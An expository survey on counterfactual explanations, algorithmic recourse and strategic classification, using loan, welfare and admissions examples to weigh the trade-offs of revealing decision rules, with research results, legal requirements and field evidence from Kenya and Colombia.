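A lender can explain its decision to each person it refuses, instead of announcing part of its rule to everyone. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of Mario, a homeowner who is refused a loan for renovations. He might ask which factors led to the refusal and what he could change to get a loan in future.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a different application that the lender would have accepted, such as the same one with €5,000 more in savings. *Recourse* is a change the applicant can make that would reverse the decision. Counterfactual explanations often describe such a change, but not always. Telling Mario that the lender would have accepted him at age 28 is a counterfactual explanation, but it gives him no recourse because he cannot change his age.

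### What one explanation reveals

Suppose the lender in the running example, which gives payment history a weight of 0.8 and savings a weight of 0.6, has a pass mark of 1. It refuses the average applicant, at (0, 0), and says that a payment history of 0.5 and savings of 1 would have just passed. The applicant now knows one point on the *decision boundary*, the line that separates applications the lender accepts from those it refuses. But many lines pass through that point, and each belongs to a different rule.

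| Possible rule, with a pass mark of 1 | Payment history needed if savings stay at 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 on payment history, 0.6 on savings | 1.25 |
| 0.67 on each | 1.5 |
| Savings alone | No amount is enough |

An applicant who finds it easier to pay bills than to save can't tell from the explanation whether paying bills alone would work. If the lender had described an acceptable application without mentioning that it only just qualified, the applicant would know even less.

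However, an applicant can learn much more if they know how the lender chooses its explanations. Suppose the lender always describes the nearest acceptable application, measured in a straight line, which here is (0.8, 0.6). The shortest route from a point to a line meets the line at a right angle, so only one boundary fits, and the applicant can work out the whole rule. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one exact explanation is enough for any number of features, as long as the rule is a weighted sum with a cut-off and the distance measure is smooth.

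If the lender instead measures distance by adding up the changes in each feature, the nearest acceptable application is (1.25, 0). This shows only that a unit of payment history earns at least as many points as a unit of savings. Otto and colleagues show that, with distance measures like this one, recovering the rule can take up to one more explanation than there are features, or 25 for a rule with 24 features. For more complicated rules, *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives how the error in a reconstructed rule depends on the number of explanations collected. One applicant won't see that many explanations, but a competitor who submits invented applications might.

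The choice of explanation also affects whether people act on it. Under the running example's cost function, reaching (0.8, 0.6) costs 0.5, (0.5, 1) costs 0.625, and (1.25, 0) costs 0.78. If the loan is worth 0.7, an applicant who hears only about (1.25, 0) will give up, although either of the other two options would have been worth the cost.

### Choosing which change to recommend

An explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, simulated 100 people who wanted a lower predicted score, as a driver might want a lower insurance premium. When the explanation was a straight-line approximation of the rule near the person's current position, produced by a popular tool called LIME, 95% of them made changes whose burden outweighed the benefit. With a curved approximation, 49% did. Both kinds of approximation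 can exaggerate how much a change will help.

Nobody ended up worse off when the explanation gave a specific change and the true score it would bring. This held even when the researchers picked the changes at random, because people could decline a change if the gain wasn't worth the effort. The guarantee assumes that people either follow the recommendation or do nothing, and that the rule stays the same. The recommended change also may not be the easiest one that would work.

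A lender may have good reason to recommend a more demanding change. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020), the lender gives each refused applicant one example of an acceptable application. Applicants follow the example if the change takes no more effort than the loan is worth. From the examples on its list that an applicant would follow, the lender chooses the one with the highest chance of repayment.

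The paper gives the example of a student under 25 from a credit-card dataset, whose estimated risk of default is 16%. In the explanation that is easiest to follow, the student would cut the monthly bill by about $150 and limit high spending to two months in six, which lowers the risk to 13%. In the lender's preferred explanation, the student would cut the bill by about $400, limit high spending to one month in six and pay off slightly more, which lowers it to 11%. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the bigger change is probably better for the student in the long run. That may be true, but the student can't choose between the two without being shown the easier one.

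The lender also limits how many different examples it gives out, partly to protect its rule. Finding the most profitable list of a given length is NP-hard. But each new example adds less profit as the list grows. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez show that, because of this, repeatedly adding whichever example raises profit most always achieves at least 63% of the best possible profit.

The lender can do better still by choosing its rule and its explanations together. In one of the paper's examples, the lender's profit on each loan is the chance of repayment minus 0.1, and there are three types of applicant.

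| Type | Share of applicants | Chance of repayment | Cost of becoming type A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | – |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0.3 |
| C | 10% | 40% | 0.4 |

Every type is profitable, and the lender would earn 0.44 per applicant by accepting everyone (an additional calculation). If it accepts only type A and shows everyone else what a type A application looks like, they all make the change and it earns 0.9. The lender refuses people it could profitably have accepted because refusal makes them improve. By the model's measure, these people are each worse off by 0.3 or 0.4, since they would otherwise have had the loan without effort. The model doesn't include other benefits of better finances.

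In simulations on LendingClub loans and the credit-card data, explanations chosen for profit earned the lender more than giving no explanations or giving those that required the least change from applicants. On the credit-card data, though, most people who responded improved little unless the lender also adapted its rule. The most profitable list of explanations included none suited to cardholders over 60 until the researchers required examples for every age group.

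### Recommendations worth following

In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021) consider a lender that recommends a change without telling applicants what effect it will have. One department has already fixed the decision rule, and another gives advice. Applicants have a prior belief about the rule, and they know how the lender decides what to recommend. This is a form of *Bayesian persuasion*, in which a better-informed party commits in advance to a policy for what to tell others and uses it to influence what they do.

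In the paper's main example, the lender wants as many applicants as possible to pay off debt, whether or not they get a loan. As in the model of Hardt and colleagues, acceptance is worth 2 more to the applicant than refusal. Paying off the debt costs c. The applicant thinks there is a probability m that paying would turn a refusal into an acceptance. Otherwise the cut-off is either so low that they would pass without paying or so high that they would fail even if they paid.

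The lender always recommends paying when it would make the difference, and recommends it with probability q when it wouldn't. Applicants will follow the recommendation if the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected cost:

2m ≥ c × [m + q(1 − m)].

This is the *incentive condition*. The highest value of q that satisfies it is

q = m(2 − c) ÷ [c(1 − m)],

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

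Suppose c = 1 and m = 0.3. Then q is 3/7, and the lender recommends paying with a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. An applicant who receives the recommendation knows that paying has a 50% chance of helping, which is just enough to make a benefit of 2 worth a cost of 1. The table compares this policy with the alternatives, and its figures are additional calculations.

| Policy | Chance that the applicant pays off debt | Applicant's expected gain compared with silence |
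|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0.3 |
| Recommendations | 60% | 0 |

If the lender says nothing, the applicant doesn't pay, because a 30% chance of gaining 2 isn't worth 1. Under full disclosure, they pay only when doing so gets them the loan. Recommendations double the lender's success rate compared with full disclosure, but the applicant gains nothing on average. In 100 such cases, 60 people pay off debt, and 30 of them get a loan because of it. If the other two possibilities are equally likely, 15 would have got a loan anyway and the lender still refuses 15.

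Harris and colleagues write that neither side is ever worse off in expectation, but for applicants this is true only compared with silence, not with full disclosure. Applicants who pay off debt may also benefit in ways the model doesn't count, and the paper treats creditworthiness as something both sides want. But if the lender had to state the true result of each recommended change, as in the model of Vo and colleagues, it would lose its advantage, because only the 30 people who needed to pay would do so.

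Recommendations can serve the lender far better than full disclosure or silence. If paying off debt costs only 0.02 and there is a 0.99% chance that it matters, recommendations persuade applicants to do it 99% of the time. Full disclosure would persuade them 0.99% of the time, and silence would never persuade them. Harris and colleagues also simulated applicants based on 9,282 people with home-equity credit lines, but invented the costs and effects of each action. The best recommendations always did at least as well for the lender as silence or disclosure, and their average advantage grew as applicants became less certain of the rule.

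These results hold only if the lender knows applicants' beliefs and costs and keeps to its announced policy. They also depend on applicants keeping their recommendations private, because people who compared them might be able to reconstruct the rule.

### Acceptance without improvement

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that people who reach a better profile become as likely to repay as people who already had it. This assumption fails if the advice is to game the rule. Suppose the pass mark is 1 for the lender that weights payment history at 0.6 and available credit at 0.8, although only payment history affects repayment. An applicant at (0, 0) can pass by raising available credit by 1.25, at a cost of 0.78, without becoming any more likely to repay. Passing through payment history alone takes an increase of 1.67, at a cost of 1.39. An applicant advised to make the lower-cost of these two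 changes would therefore be told to open credit cards.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. Taking cough drops might get a visitor in, but it doesn't lower the risk of infection as vaccination does. Their method recommends the easiest change that gives the applicant a high enough chance of being qualified afterwards, so it recommends only changes to causes of the outcome. With a suitable predictor, a high chance of improvement also guarantees a high chance of acceptance. For instance, if the decision-maker accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, a 95% chance of improvement guarantees at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

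They tested this in simulations, one of which predicted programmers' skill from their education, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Standard methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding more commits, and almost nobody became qualified. The new method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which worked but took more effort, so some real applicants might not follow the advice. In the lending example, someone for whom the loan is worth 1 would open cards but wouldn't make the larger change to their payment history. The simulations also assume that the decision-maker knows exactly what causes what, which few lenders do.

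Advice to game the rule may also stop working before the applicant reapplies. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of job applicants who are advised to increase their GitHub activity. Many do so, some with tools that generate commits automatically. Activity then no longer predicts skill, so it stops helping applicants once the company retrains its model. A master's degree in software engineering would probably still help, because studying for it builds skill. In the paper's simulations, advice to change only causes of the outcome stayed valid in a wide range of settings, while standard advice often failed.

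In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have the lender anticipate this problem when it designs its rule. In their simulations on credit data, the advantage of such a rule over an ordinary one grew as applicants responded more strongly to advice.

Even good advice can fail if places are limited. If a university with 100 places tells 200 refused applicants how to reach last year's cut-off, and all of them do, at least 100 will still miss out. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes choosing who receives advice and what score they should aim for, so that more of those who follow it succeed. In simulations, giving each person their own target could make the advice more reliable, but following it took more effort.

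Some refused applicants don't want advice, because they think the decision was wrong. König and colleagues describe someone whom a Covid screening model rates as high-risk partly because of their country of origin. The person can't change their country of origin, but knowing that the model used it gives them grounds to challenge the decision. A lender that told applicants only about things they could change would leave out this kind of information.

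### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender must normally notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

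The federal regulator, the CFPB, amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists changes to the rules on disparate impact, on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons.

In the running example, a notice might give "insufficient savings" and "late payments" as the reasons. The applicant could tell that both features count and in which direction, but not their weights, the pass mark or how far short they fell. They also couldn't rule out other features, since the lender may have left out ones on which they did well. The applicant learns less from this notice than from a counterfactual explanation, which gives at least one combination of features that would have been enough for approval.

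In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor credit score. SCHUFA, the credit bureau that produced the score, explained its method in outline but kept the weights secret. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Credit bureaus therefore can't avoid the duty to explain on the grounds that the lender made the final decision. The ruling mainly settles who has to explain, and doesn't by itself give applicants any information about the weights.

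The court went further in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into the result. Providing only a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be, and that is close to a counterfactual explanation.

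How much an applicant can work out then depends on how the bureau answers. If the bureau names one change that would have reversed the decision, the applicant learns of one application that would have been accepted. If it instead states how many points one more unit of each feature would have added, and the score is a weighted sum, the applicant learns every weight. The ruling doesn't require that much detail. A bureau that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

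Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. People have this right when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions based on most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, even if a person makes the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

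It is less clear when lenders must comply. The EU amended the act in 2026 but kept its general start date of 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so it appears to have applied since that date. But the amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A lender could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until then because its system doesn't yet legally count as high-risk.

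When the right under Article 86 applies, an applicant should be able to learn which factors mattered most and how much the decision relied on the system's output. The article doesn't expressly require the lender to disclose weights or a cut-off, or to identify a change that would reverse the decision.

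## Rules that are revised over time

Universities often publish the cut-off scores from past years, but applicants have to prepare before they know this year's. Most of the models so far cover a single round of decisions, while *online strategic classification* studies applicants who arrive one after another. In each round, the decision-maker sets a rule, the next applicant changes their features, and the decision-maker makes a decision based on the changed features. It then learns whether that applicant was actually qualified, and can revise the rule before the next one arrives. Researchers judge the decision-maker by its total number of mistakes, whereas the price of opacity compares error rates in a single round.

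### A map of possible changes

In these models, a *manipulation graph* usually shows which changes applicants can make. Each dot is a profile, meaning one possible combination of features. An arrow from one dot to another means that an applicant with the first profile can change it into the second.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) uses a star-shaped graph to show why learning gets harder when people respond to the rule. Suppose the central dot represents loan applicants with no savings account, and each of the ten dots around it represents holders of a different account. Applicants have time to open or close one account before they apply, so a line joins the centre to each outer dot, but no line joins two outer dots. The lender knows that it should accept the holders of just one of these accounts, but not which one. Applicants who hold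 the right account are qualified, and so are those with no account, since they can open it.

An ordinary learning method would take a majority vote among the rules that might still be right. Normally, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with ten rules the lender would make at most three mistakes. In this example, the lender can keep making mistakes forever. Each account gets only one vote in ten, so the lender refuses everyone. An applicant with no account sees that opening one won't help and does nothing, and the lender wrongly refuses them. Under any of the ten rules, this applicant would have opened the required account and been accepted, so the mistake eliminates no rules and the lender repeats it with the next such applicant.

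Ahmadi and colleagues solve this by requiring fewer votes. Their lender accepts a profile if at least one in Δ + 2 of the remaining rules accepts it, where Δ is the largest number of lines that meet at any dot. Here Δ is 10, so the threshold is one in twelve. One vote in ten is enough, and the lender accepts all ten accounts. It makes mistakes only about people who hold a wrong account, and each mistake eliminates that account, so it makes at most nine. On any graph, the method makes at most (Δ + 2) ln N mistakes, where N is the number of possible rules. No deterministic method (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee fewer than Δ − 1 mistakes on the star.

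The *Littlestone dimension*, d, is a finer measure of difficulty. It is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner would make on the worst possible sequence of people if nobody could change their profile. In the savings example d is 1, because the lender could refuse everyone until its first mistake revealed the right account. When people can respond to a published rule, the worst-case number of mistakes rises to about d × k_out, where k_out is the largest number of profiles that any one profile can be changed into.

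That figure can be far too pessimistic for a particular graph. For example, if every profile can be turned into every other, k_out may be infinite, but either everyone can reach an accepted profile or nobody can, so the lender learns which from a single mistake. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives a measure that equals the worst case for any graph and list of rules, if the lender publishes its rule and makes no random choices.

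### Responding to last year's rule

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang study applicants who know every past rule but not the current one. Let h_t be the rule in round t, with a value of 1 for profiles it accepts and 0 for profiles it refuses. Applicants estimate it by

(h_{t−1} + γh_{t−2} + γ²h_{t−3} + …) ÷ (1 + γ + γ² + …),

and move to whichever profile within reach has the highest average. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long their memory is. If γ is close to 0, they look only at last year's rule, and if it is close to 1, they give all past rules nearly equal weight.

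Applicants in this model eventually see every rule exactly, so the secrecy is milder than that of a lender that never reveals any of its rules. Even so, the delay can be harmful. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Current rule | Guaranteed limit on mistakes |
|---|---|
| Published | d × k_out |
| Hidden | d × k_out × k_in ÷ (1 − γ), or N if that is smaller |

Here k_in is the largest number of profiles that can be turned into a single profile. Hiding the current rule therefore adds a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for long memories and a penalty of k_in for profiles that many different people can imitate.

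### The cost of long memories

The first penalty arises because applicants keep acting on rules the lender has dropped. Suppose a lender has 1,000 branches, and applicants can get either a credit card or a savings plan before they apply. The lender should accept people with cards at every branch except one, where it should accept people with savings plans, but it doesn't know which branch that is. If its rule is public, it can accept people with cards at every branch until its first mistake reveals the exception. It then changes the rule at that branch, applicants there get savings plans, and the lender makes no more mistakes.

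If the rule is hidden, applicants at that branch remember a long run of rules that favoured cards, so they keep getting cards and the lender keeps refusing qualified people. After n rounds of the new rule, cards still have a weight of γⁿ in applicants' estimate, and savings plans have 1 − γⁿ. If the next applicants all come to that branch, the first 7 make the wrong choice when γ is 0.9, and the first 69 when γ is 0.99 (additional calculations). The lender can't avoid this by accepting both products for a while, because it would then let in unqualified people who already had cards.

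Shao and colleagues give two methods for limiting the damage. In the first, the lender keeps each rule until the lender has made a set number of mistakes with it (12 if γ is 0.9). By then the current rule has at least two thirds of the weight in applicants' estimate, so anyone who can pass it moves to a profile it accepts. The lender learns from only the last of these mistakes.

In the second method, the lender starts by accepting every profile that any possible rule would accept and withdraws profiles only after wrongly accepting someone. Its rule can only get stricter, so it has always accepted the profiles that the right rule accepts, and applicants' memories don't mislead them about those profiles. The lender makes at most 2N mistakes however long applicants' memories are, but this bound is useful only if the list of possible rules is short.

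### Why hopeless applicants move

The second penalty arises because applicants with wrong beliefs about the rule hide information from the lender. Under a published rule, people who can't reach an accepted profile have no reason to change theirs. If the lender wrongly refuses one of them, it sees their real profile and can eliminate every rule that would also have refused them. Under a hidden rule, the same person may think another profile has a better chance, move to it, and still be refused. The lender then sees only the new profile, which people with many different original profiles could have reached.

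Suppose applicants come from five professions, each with ten certificates of its own, and the lender should accept just one of the fifty certificates. Anyone in a profession can get one of its certificates or register as self-employed, and self-employed people can claim any profession. The lender begins by refusing everyone. If applicants know this, the first qualified person it refuses will not have changed their profile, so the lender can see which profession is the right one. It then finds the right certificate after at most nine more mistakes.

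If that person instead registers as self-employed, the lender learns only that a qualified applicant came from one of the five professions, which it already knew. Shao and colleagues prove that in cases like this one, a deterministic lender can do no better than eliminate one certificate per mistake, so it may make 49 mistakes instead of 10. In the worst case, the same thing happens even if applicants know the rule, but register as self-employed instead of staying put when nothing they do can help.

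Each penalty is unavoidable in some range. For any γ, cases like the one with the branches force about d ÷ (1 − γ) mistakes, or N if that is smaller. If applicants look only at the previous rule, other cases force about d × k_in × k_out mistakes. The guarantee in the table multiplies the two penalties, but Shao and colleagues have no case that forces both at once. If γ is 0.9 and k_in is 5, the guarantee allows about 50 times as many mistakes as under a published rule. Whether hiding the rule can cause that many is an open question.

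Applicants who experiment can cause even more mistakes. In some standard models of learning, people usually choose whatever worked best in the past but occasionally try something else. Shao and colleagues find that under two of these models, a lender choosing between only two rules, one of them perfect, can make mistakes without limit as more applicants arrive.

### Showing applicants the random choice

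Ahmadi and colleagues also study a lender that picks its rule at random in each round, and they no longer assume that a perfect rule exists. An imaginary adversary chooses each applicant, knowing the probability of each rule but not which one the lender picked. The lender's *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number that the best single rule would have made if applicants had responded to that rule throughout. *Linear* regret grows in proportion to the number of applicants. *Sublinear* regret grows more slowly, so the lender's error rate approaches that of the best single rule or falls below it.

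Suppose the lender in the savings example picks one of the ten accounts with equal odds, and the adversary sends only qualified people without accounts and unqualified people who each hold one account. If the lender announces its pick before applicants respond, the qualified people open the right account and always get the loan. Unqualified people get it only if the lender picks the account they hold, so the lender is wrong at most 10% of the time on average. If the lender hides its pick, the qualified people have to guess, and nine in ten guess wrong.

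Other odds don't solve the problem. Whatever odds the lender chooses, the adversary can make a lender with a hidden pick wrong at least half the time if opening and closing accounts is free:

- If having no account gives at least a 50% chance of acceptance, the adversary sends unqualified account holders, who can close their accounts.
- If one of the accounts gives at least a 50% chance, the adversary sends an unqualified person who holds it.
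- Otherwise, it sends a qualified person without an account, whose best chance is below 50%.

At most one of the ten fixed rules would misclassify each of these applicants, so the best of those rules is wrong at most 10% of the time. Over 1,000 applicants, the lender makes at least 500 mistakes on average and the best fixed rule makes at most 100. The lender's regret, which is the difference between the two, therefore grows linearly with the number of applicants.

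Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the lender can always achieve sublinear regret if it shows applicants the rule it picked. Every so often, it accepts everyone, so applicants have no reason to change their profiles. It then sees an applicant's real profile and can work out how each rule would have judged them. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improves the method by also learning from refusals, since people who know the rule and still fail haven't changed their profile. Regret then grows only with √(T ln N), where T is the number of applicants and N is the number of rules. This is the best possible rate even when nobody responds to the rule. With ten rules and 10,000 applicants, the method would accept about 150 people unconditionally, which few real lenders would be willing to do.

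In ordinary adversarial learning, a learner benefits from hiding its random choices, because its opponent could exploit them. Here the adversary still has to choose the next applicant without knowing the lender's random pick. But a qualified applicant and the lender both want the loan to go ahead, and knowing the pick lets the applicant make the change that gets it approved.

Braverman and Garg, and Geary and Gouk, found that choosing a rule at random can improve accuracy even if applicants know only the odds of each rule being used. Their results concern fixed populations, while the adversary here can choose each applicant to suit the current odds. Showing applicants which rule was drawn doesn't always help much either. Hutton and colleagues prove that if a perfect rule exists and enough applicants arrive, the worst case for random methods is about as bad as the known worst case for deterministic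 ones.

### Accuracy and welfare

All these bounds describe the worst case. If a lender rarely changes its rule, most applicants will have a nearly correct estimate of it, and hiding it may make very little difference. The bounds for hidden rules also assume that a perfect rule exists and that the lender makes no random choices, so an adversary can predict what it will do next. Shao and colleagues leave open what happens without these assumptions.

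The pace of revision can also change who responds to whom. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) consider applicants who adapt gradually. If the decision-maker revises its rule much faster than the applicants adapt, they start to anticipate its reactions and effectively move first, as when ride-hailing drivers log off together to trigger higher prices. In one standard prediction model where applicants' changes don't affect their true quality, both sides prefer that the applicants move first. A university that sets one cut-off a year can't react this quickly, so its applicants are more likely to react to it.

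Like the price of opacity, a count of mistakes ignores applicants' wasted effort. The models treat every change as gaming, so they can't show whether revising a rule makes people better qualified. They also assume the lender learns every applicant's true quality, although a real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) drops these last two assumptions. Its example is a college whose applicants respond to last year's admissions model by genuinely improving. The college retrains the model every year, partly on its own past decisions, and counts everyone it accepted as qualified. Some of them weren't, so the next model is more lenient. Xie and Zhang prove that the expected acceptance rate rises every year. Under certain conditions, the share of applicants who are truly qualified falls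 after the first round of responses, because an easier standard gives them less reason to improve. If the college has too few human assessments to balance its own decisions, it eventually accepts everyone.

In Xie and Zhang's simulations on artificial data and data based on German credit records, with 20 of the model's own decisions for every human assessment, acceptance rose and true qualification fell. They propose a simple correction. If the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of being qualified, the college should record them as qualified with a probability of 60% instead of always doing so. This stops the standard from drifting, but if the human assessors were biased against one group, the resulting gap in acceptance rates remains.

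## Evidence from lending, welfare programmes and admissions

Most of the behaviour described so far comes from theorems or simulated applicants. In the closest test on real people, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight paid smartphone owners in Nairobi according to how they used their phones, showing the rule to some participants and hiding it from others. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* first reported this experiment, and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) revises the estimates. Other studies cover welfare programmes, credit scores and school admissions, but few of them vary what people know about a rule's weights.

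### Paying people for how they use their phones

The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app calculates a credit score from a borrower's phone records. At the time, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan. Some borrowers study the apps closely. One fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, their app instead paid people according to a characteristic it predicted from their phone use, such as income or performance on an intelligence test. The 1,557 participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. The app recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use and offered them a new "challenge" each week.

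The first challenges measured how hard each feature was to change. Each paid people for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. People changed their behaviour roughly in proportion to the payment. They would do this if effort grew with the square of the change, as the running example assumes. They responded less to penalties than to rewards.

Some habits were much easier to change than others. The researchers estimated that an extra cent per action would lead the average person to send about 30 more texts a week but make only two more calls. People who reported advanced technical skills found changes 9% easier on average, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability found them twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

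The evidence on linked costs is weaker. When the app paid people for missed incoming calls, they also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But about 95% of such cross-effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers set all of them to zero in their model. The shopkeepers in the earlier example are harmed only if two features are strongly linked, and this experiment can't show how common such links are.

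Most models also assume that the decision-maker knows applicants' costs of changing their behaviour. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked 171 people, including academics and staff of the research centre, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Most of them thought the habits were easier to change than they were, and the correlation between their predictions and the measured costs was only 0.30. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* reports simulations of rules based on these guesses. Such a rule would have achieved about four fifths of the benefit of knowing the measured costs when predicting income, but none of the benefit when predicting intelligence.

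### Guessing wrong about a hidden rule

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a target group, such as high earners. Participants in the hidden condition learned only the target and the reward. The others also saw the formula in plain language and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Each rule used at most three features, and the researchers avoided decimals because focus groups had found them confusing.

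High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts but received more. The table shows how the ordinary rule for income rewarded these habits and how participants' behaviour changed on average.

| Weekly behaviour | Payment for each one | Change when the rule was hidden | Change when the rule was shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 cents | −4.7 | +13.7 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 cents | +12.5 | −17.5 |
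| Texts received | +0.065 cents | +17.4 | −6.5 |

At these averages, people who couldn't see the rule lowered their own payment by about 7 cents, and people who could see it raised theirs by about 15 cents (additional calculations). But the estimates are imprecise, and none of the six changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Across all the targets, 61.4% of the estimated shifts went in the wrong direction when the rule was hidden, while 75.4% went in the right direction when it was shown. Under the hidden rules, 21.1% of the shifts were in the wrong direction and statistically significant. If nobody had responded, chance would have produced about 2.5% at the usual significance threshold.

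This is misdirected effort, and it helps distinguish between models of how people guess. In the model of Bechavod and colleagues, applicants with no information change nothing. The participants in Kenya did respond, which fits better with the Bayesian model of Avasarala and colleagues, in which applicants act on prior beliefs. The errors also didn't cancel out across people, so many participants probably shared the same misconceptions. For example, they may have assumed that high earners send a lot of texts.

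People in the hidden condition had less information than most real borrowers, who have years to learn from friends, refusals and online advice. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody received a hidden challenge after seeing a formula for the same target.

### What publication cost in accuracy

Björkegren and colleagues compared the ordinary rule with one that anticipates people's responses. An ordinary rule chooses the weights β that best predict the target from people's usual features x. The manipulation-aware rule chooses weights that predict well from the features people will have after responding. It minimises the average of

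(y − α − β · (x + C⁻¹β))²,

where y is the correct payment for that person, α is a constant and C is the person's cost matrix. The term C⁻¹β is the same best response as in the running example.

If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the decision-maker could correct for it by adjusting α. Gaming reduces accuracy when some people change more than others for reasons unrelated to the target, so the manipulation-aware rule puts less weight on habits that are easy to change. For income, it cut the penalty on each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents and put no weight on texts received. It added a small penalty on texts sent or received in the evening, which are harder to change, and kept most of the reward for calls.

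The next table gives the root mean squared error in people's weekly payments across eight targets. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Rule | Hidden | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Publishing the manipulation-aware rule instead would give an error only 9.3% higher than that of the hidden ordinary rule. When both rules were published, the manipulation-aware one was 11% more accurate, a statistically significant difference.

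The researchers had predicted a loss of 9.8% from the first-stage data alone, which suggests that a lender could estimate the loss from transparency before revealing anything. Their model was much less accurate for the published ordinary rule, forecasting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

Akyol and colleagues measure the price of transparency as a ratio of squared errors, which was about 1.5 for the ordinary rule (an additional calculation). They assume that secrecy ends all gaming, and in its effect on accuracy this was nearly true here. The hidden ordinary rule's error was only about 3% higher than in weeks when nobody had a reason to change anything.

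The manipulation-aware rule was also more accurate when hidden, although its designers built it for people who could see it. In the simulations of Ghalme and colleagues, such rules usually did worse when hidden. The difference probably comes from how each rule rewards people. With a pass mark, someone who guesses slightly too low can miss out on the loan. In Kenya, payments rose gradually with the score between a minimum and a maximum, so a small mistake cost people very little.

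The 23% figure also depends heavily on the mix of targets. Some were themselves phone habits, such as the number of texts a person had sent in an earlier week. For income, which is closer to what a lender would want to know, publishing the ordinary rule raised its prediction error by less than 4%, well within the margin of error. The two published rules didn't differ significantly in their error on income either. Phone habits explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even the hidden rule predicted it poorly.

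All the responses to these rules were gaming or misdirected effort, because making more calls couldn't raise the income participants had already reported. So the experiment can't show how secrecy affects improvement.

### When officials learn the formula

The people who exploited Colombia's welfare eligibility formula were mainly officials. From 1994 to 2003, municipalities interviewed poor households and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or below could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied about 18 million urban records from this system.

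At first, many people wrongly believed that having an interview was enough to qualify. Local politicians took advantage of this by holding more interviews before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave municipal administrators the formula. From 1998, many more families scored just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

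Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people whose families had given nearly identical answers to others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, and 91% had their interviews after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, all with a score of 31. The records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person for all of them.

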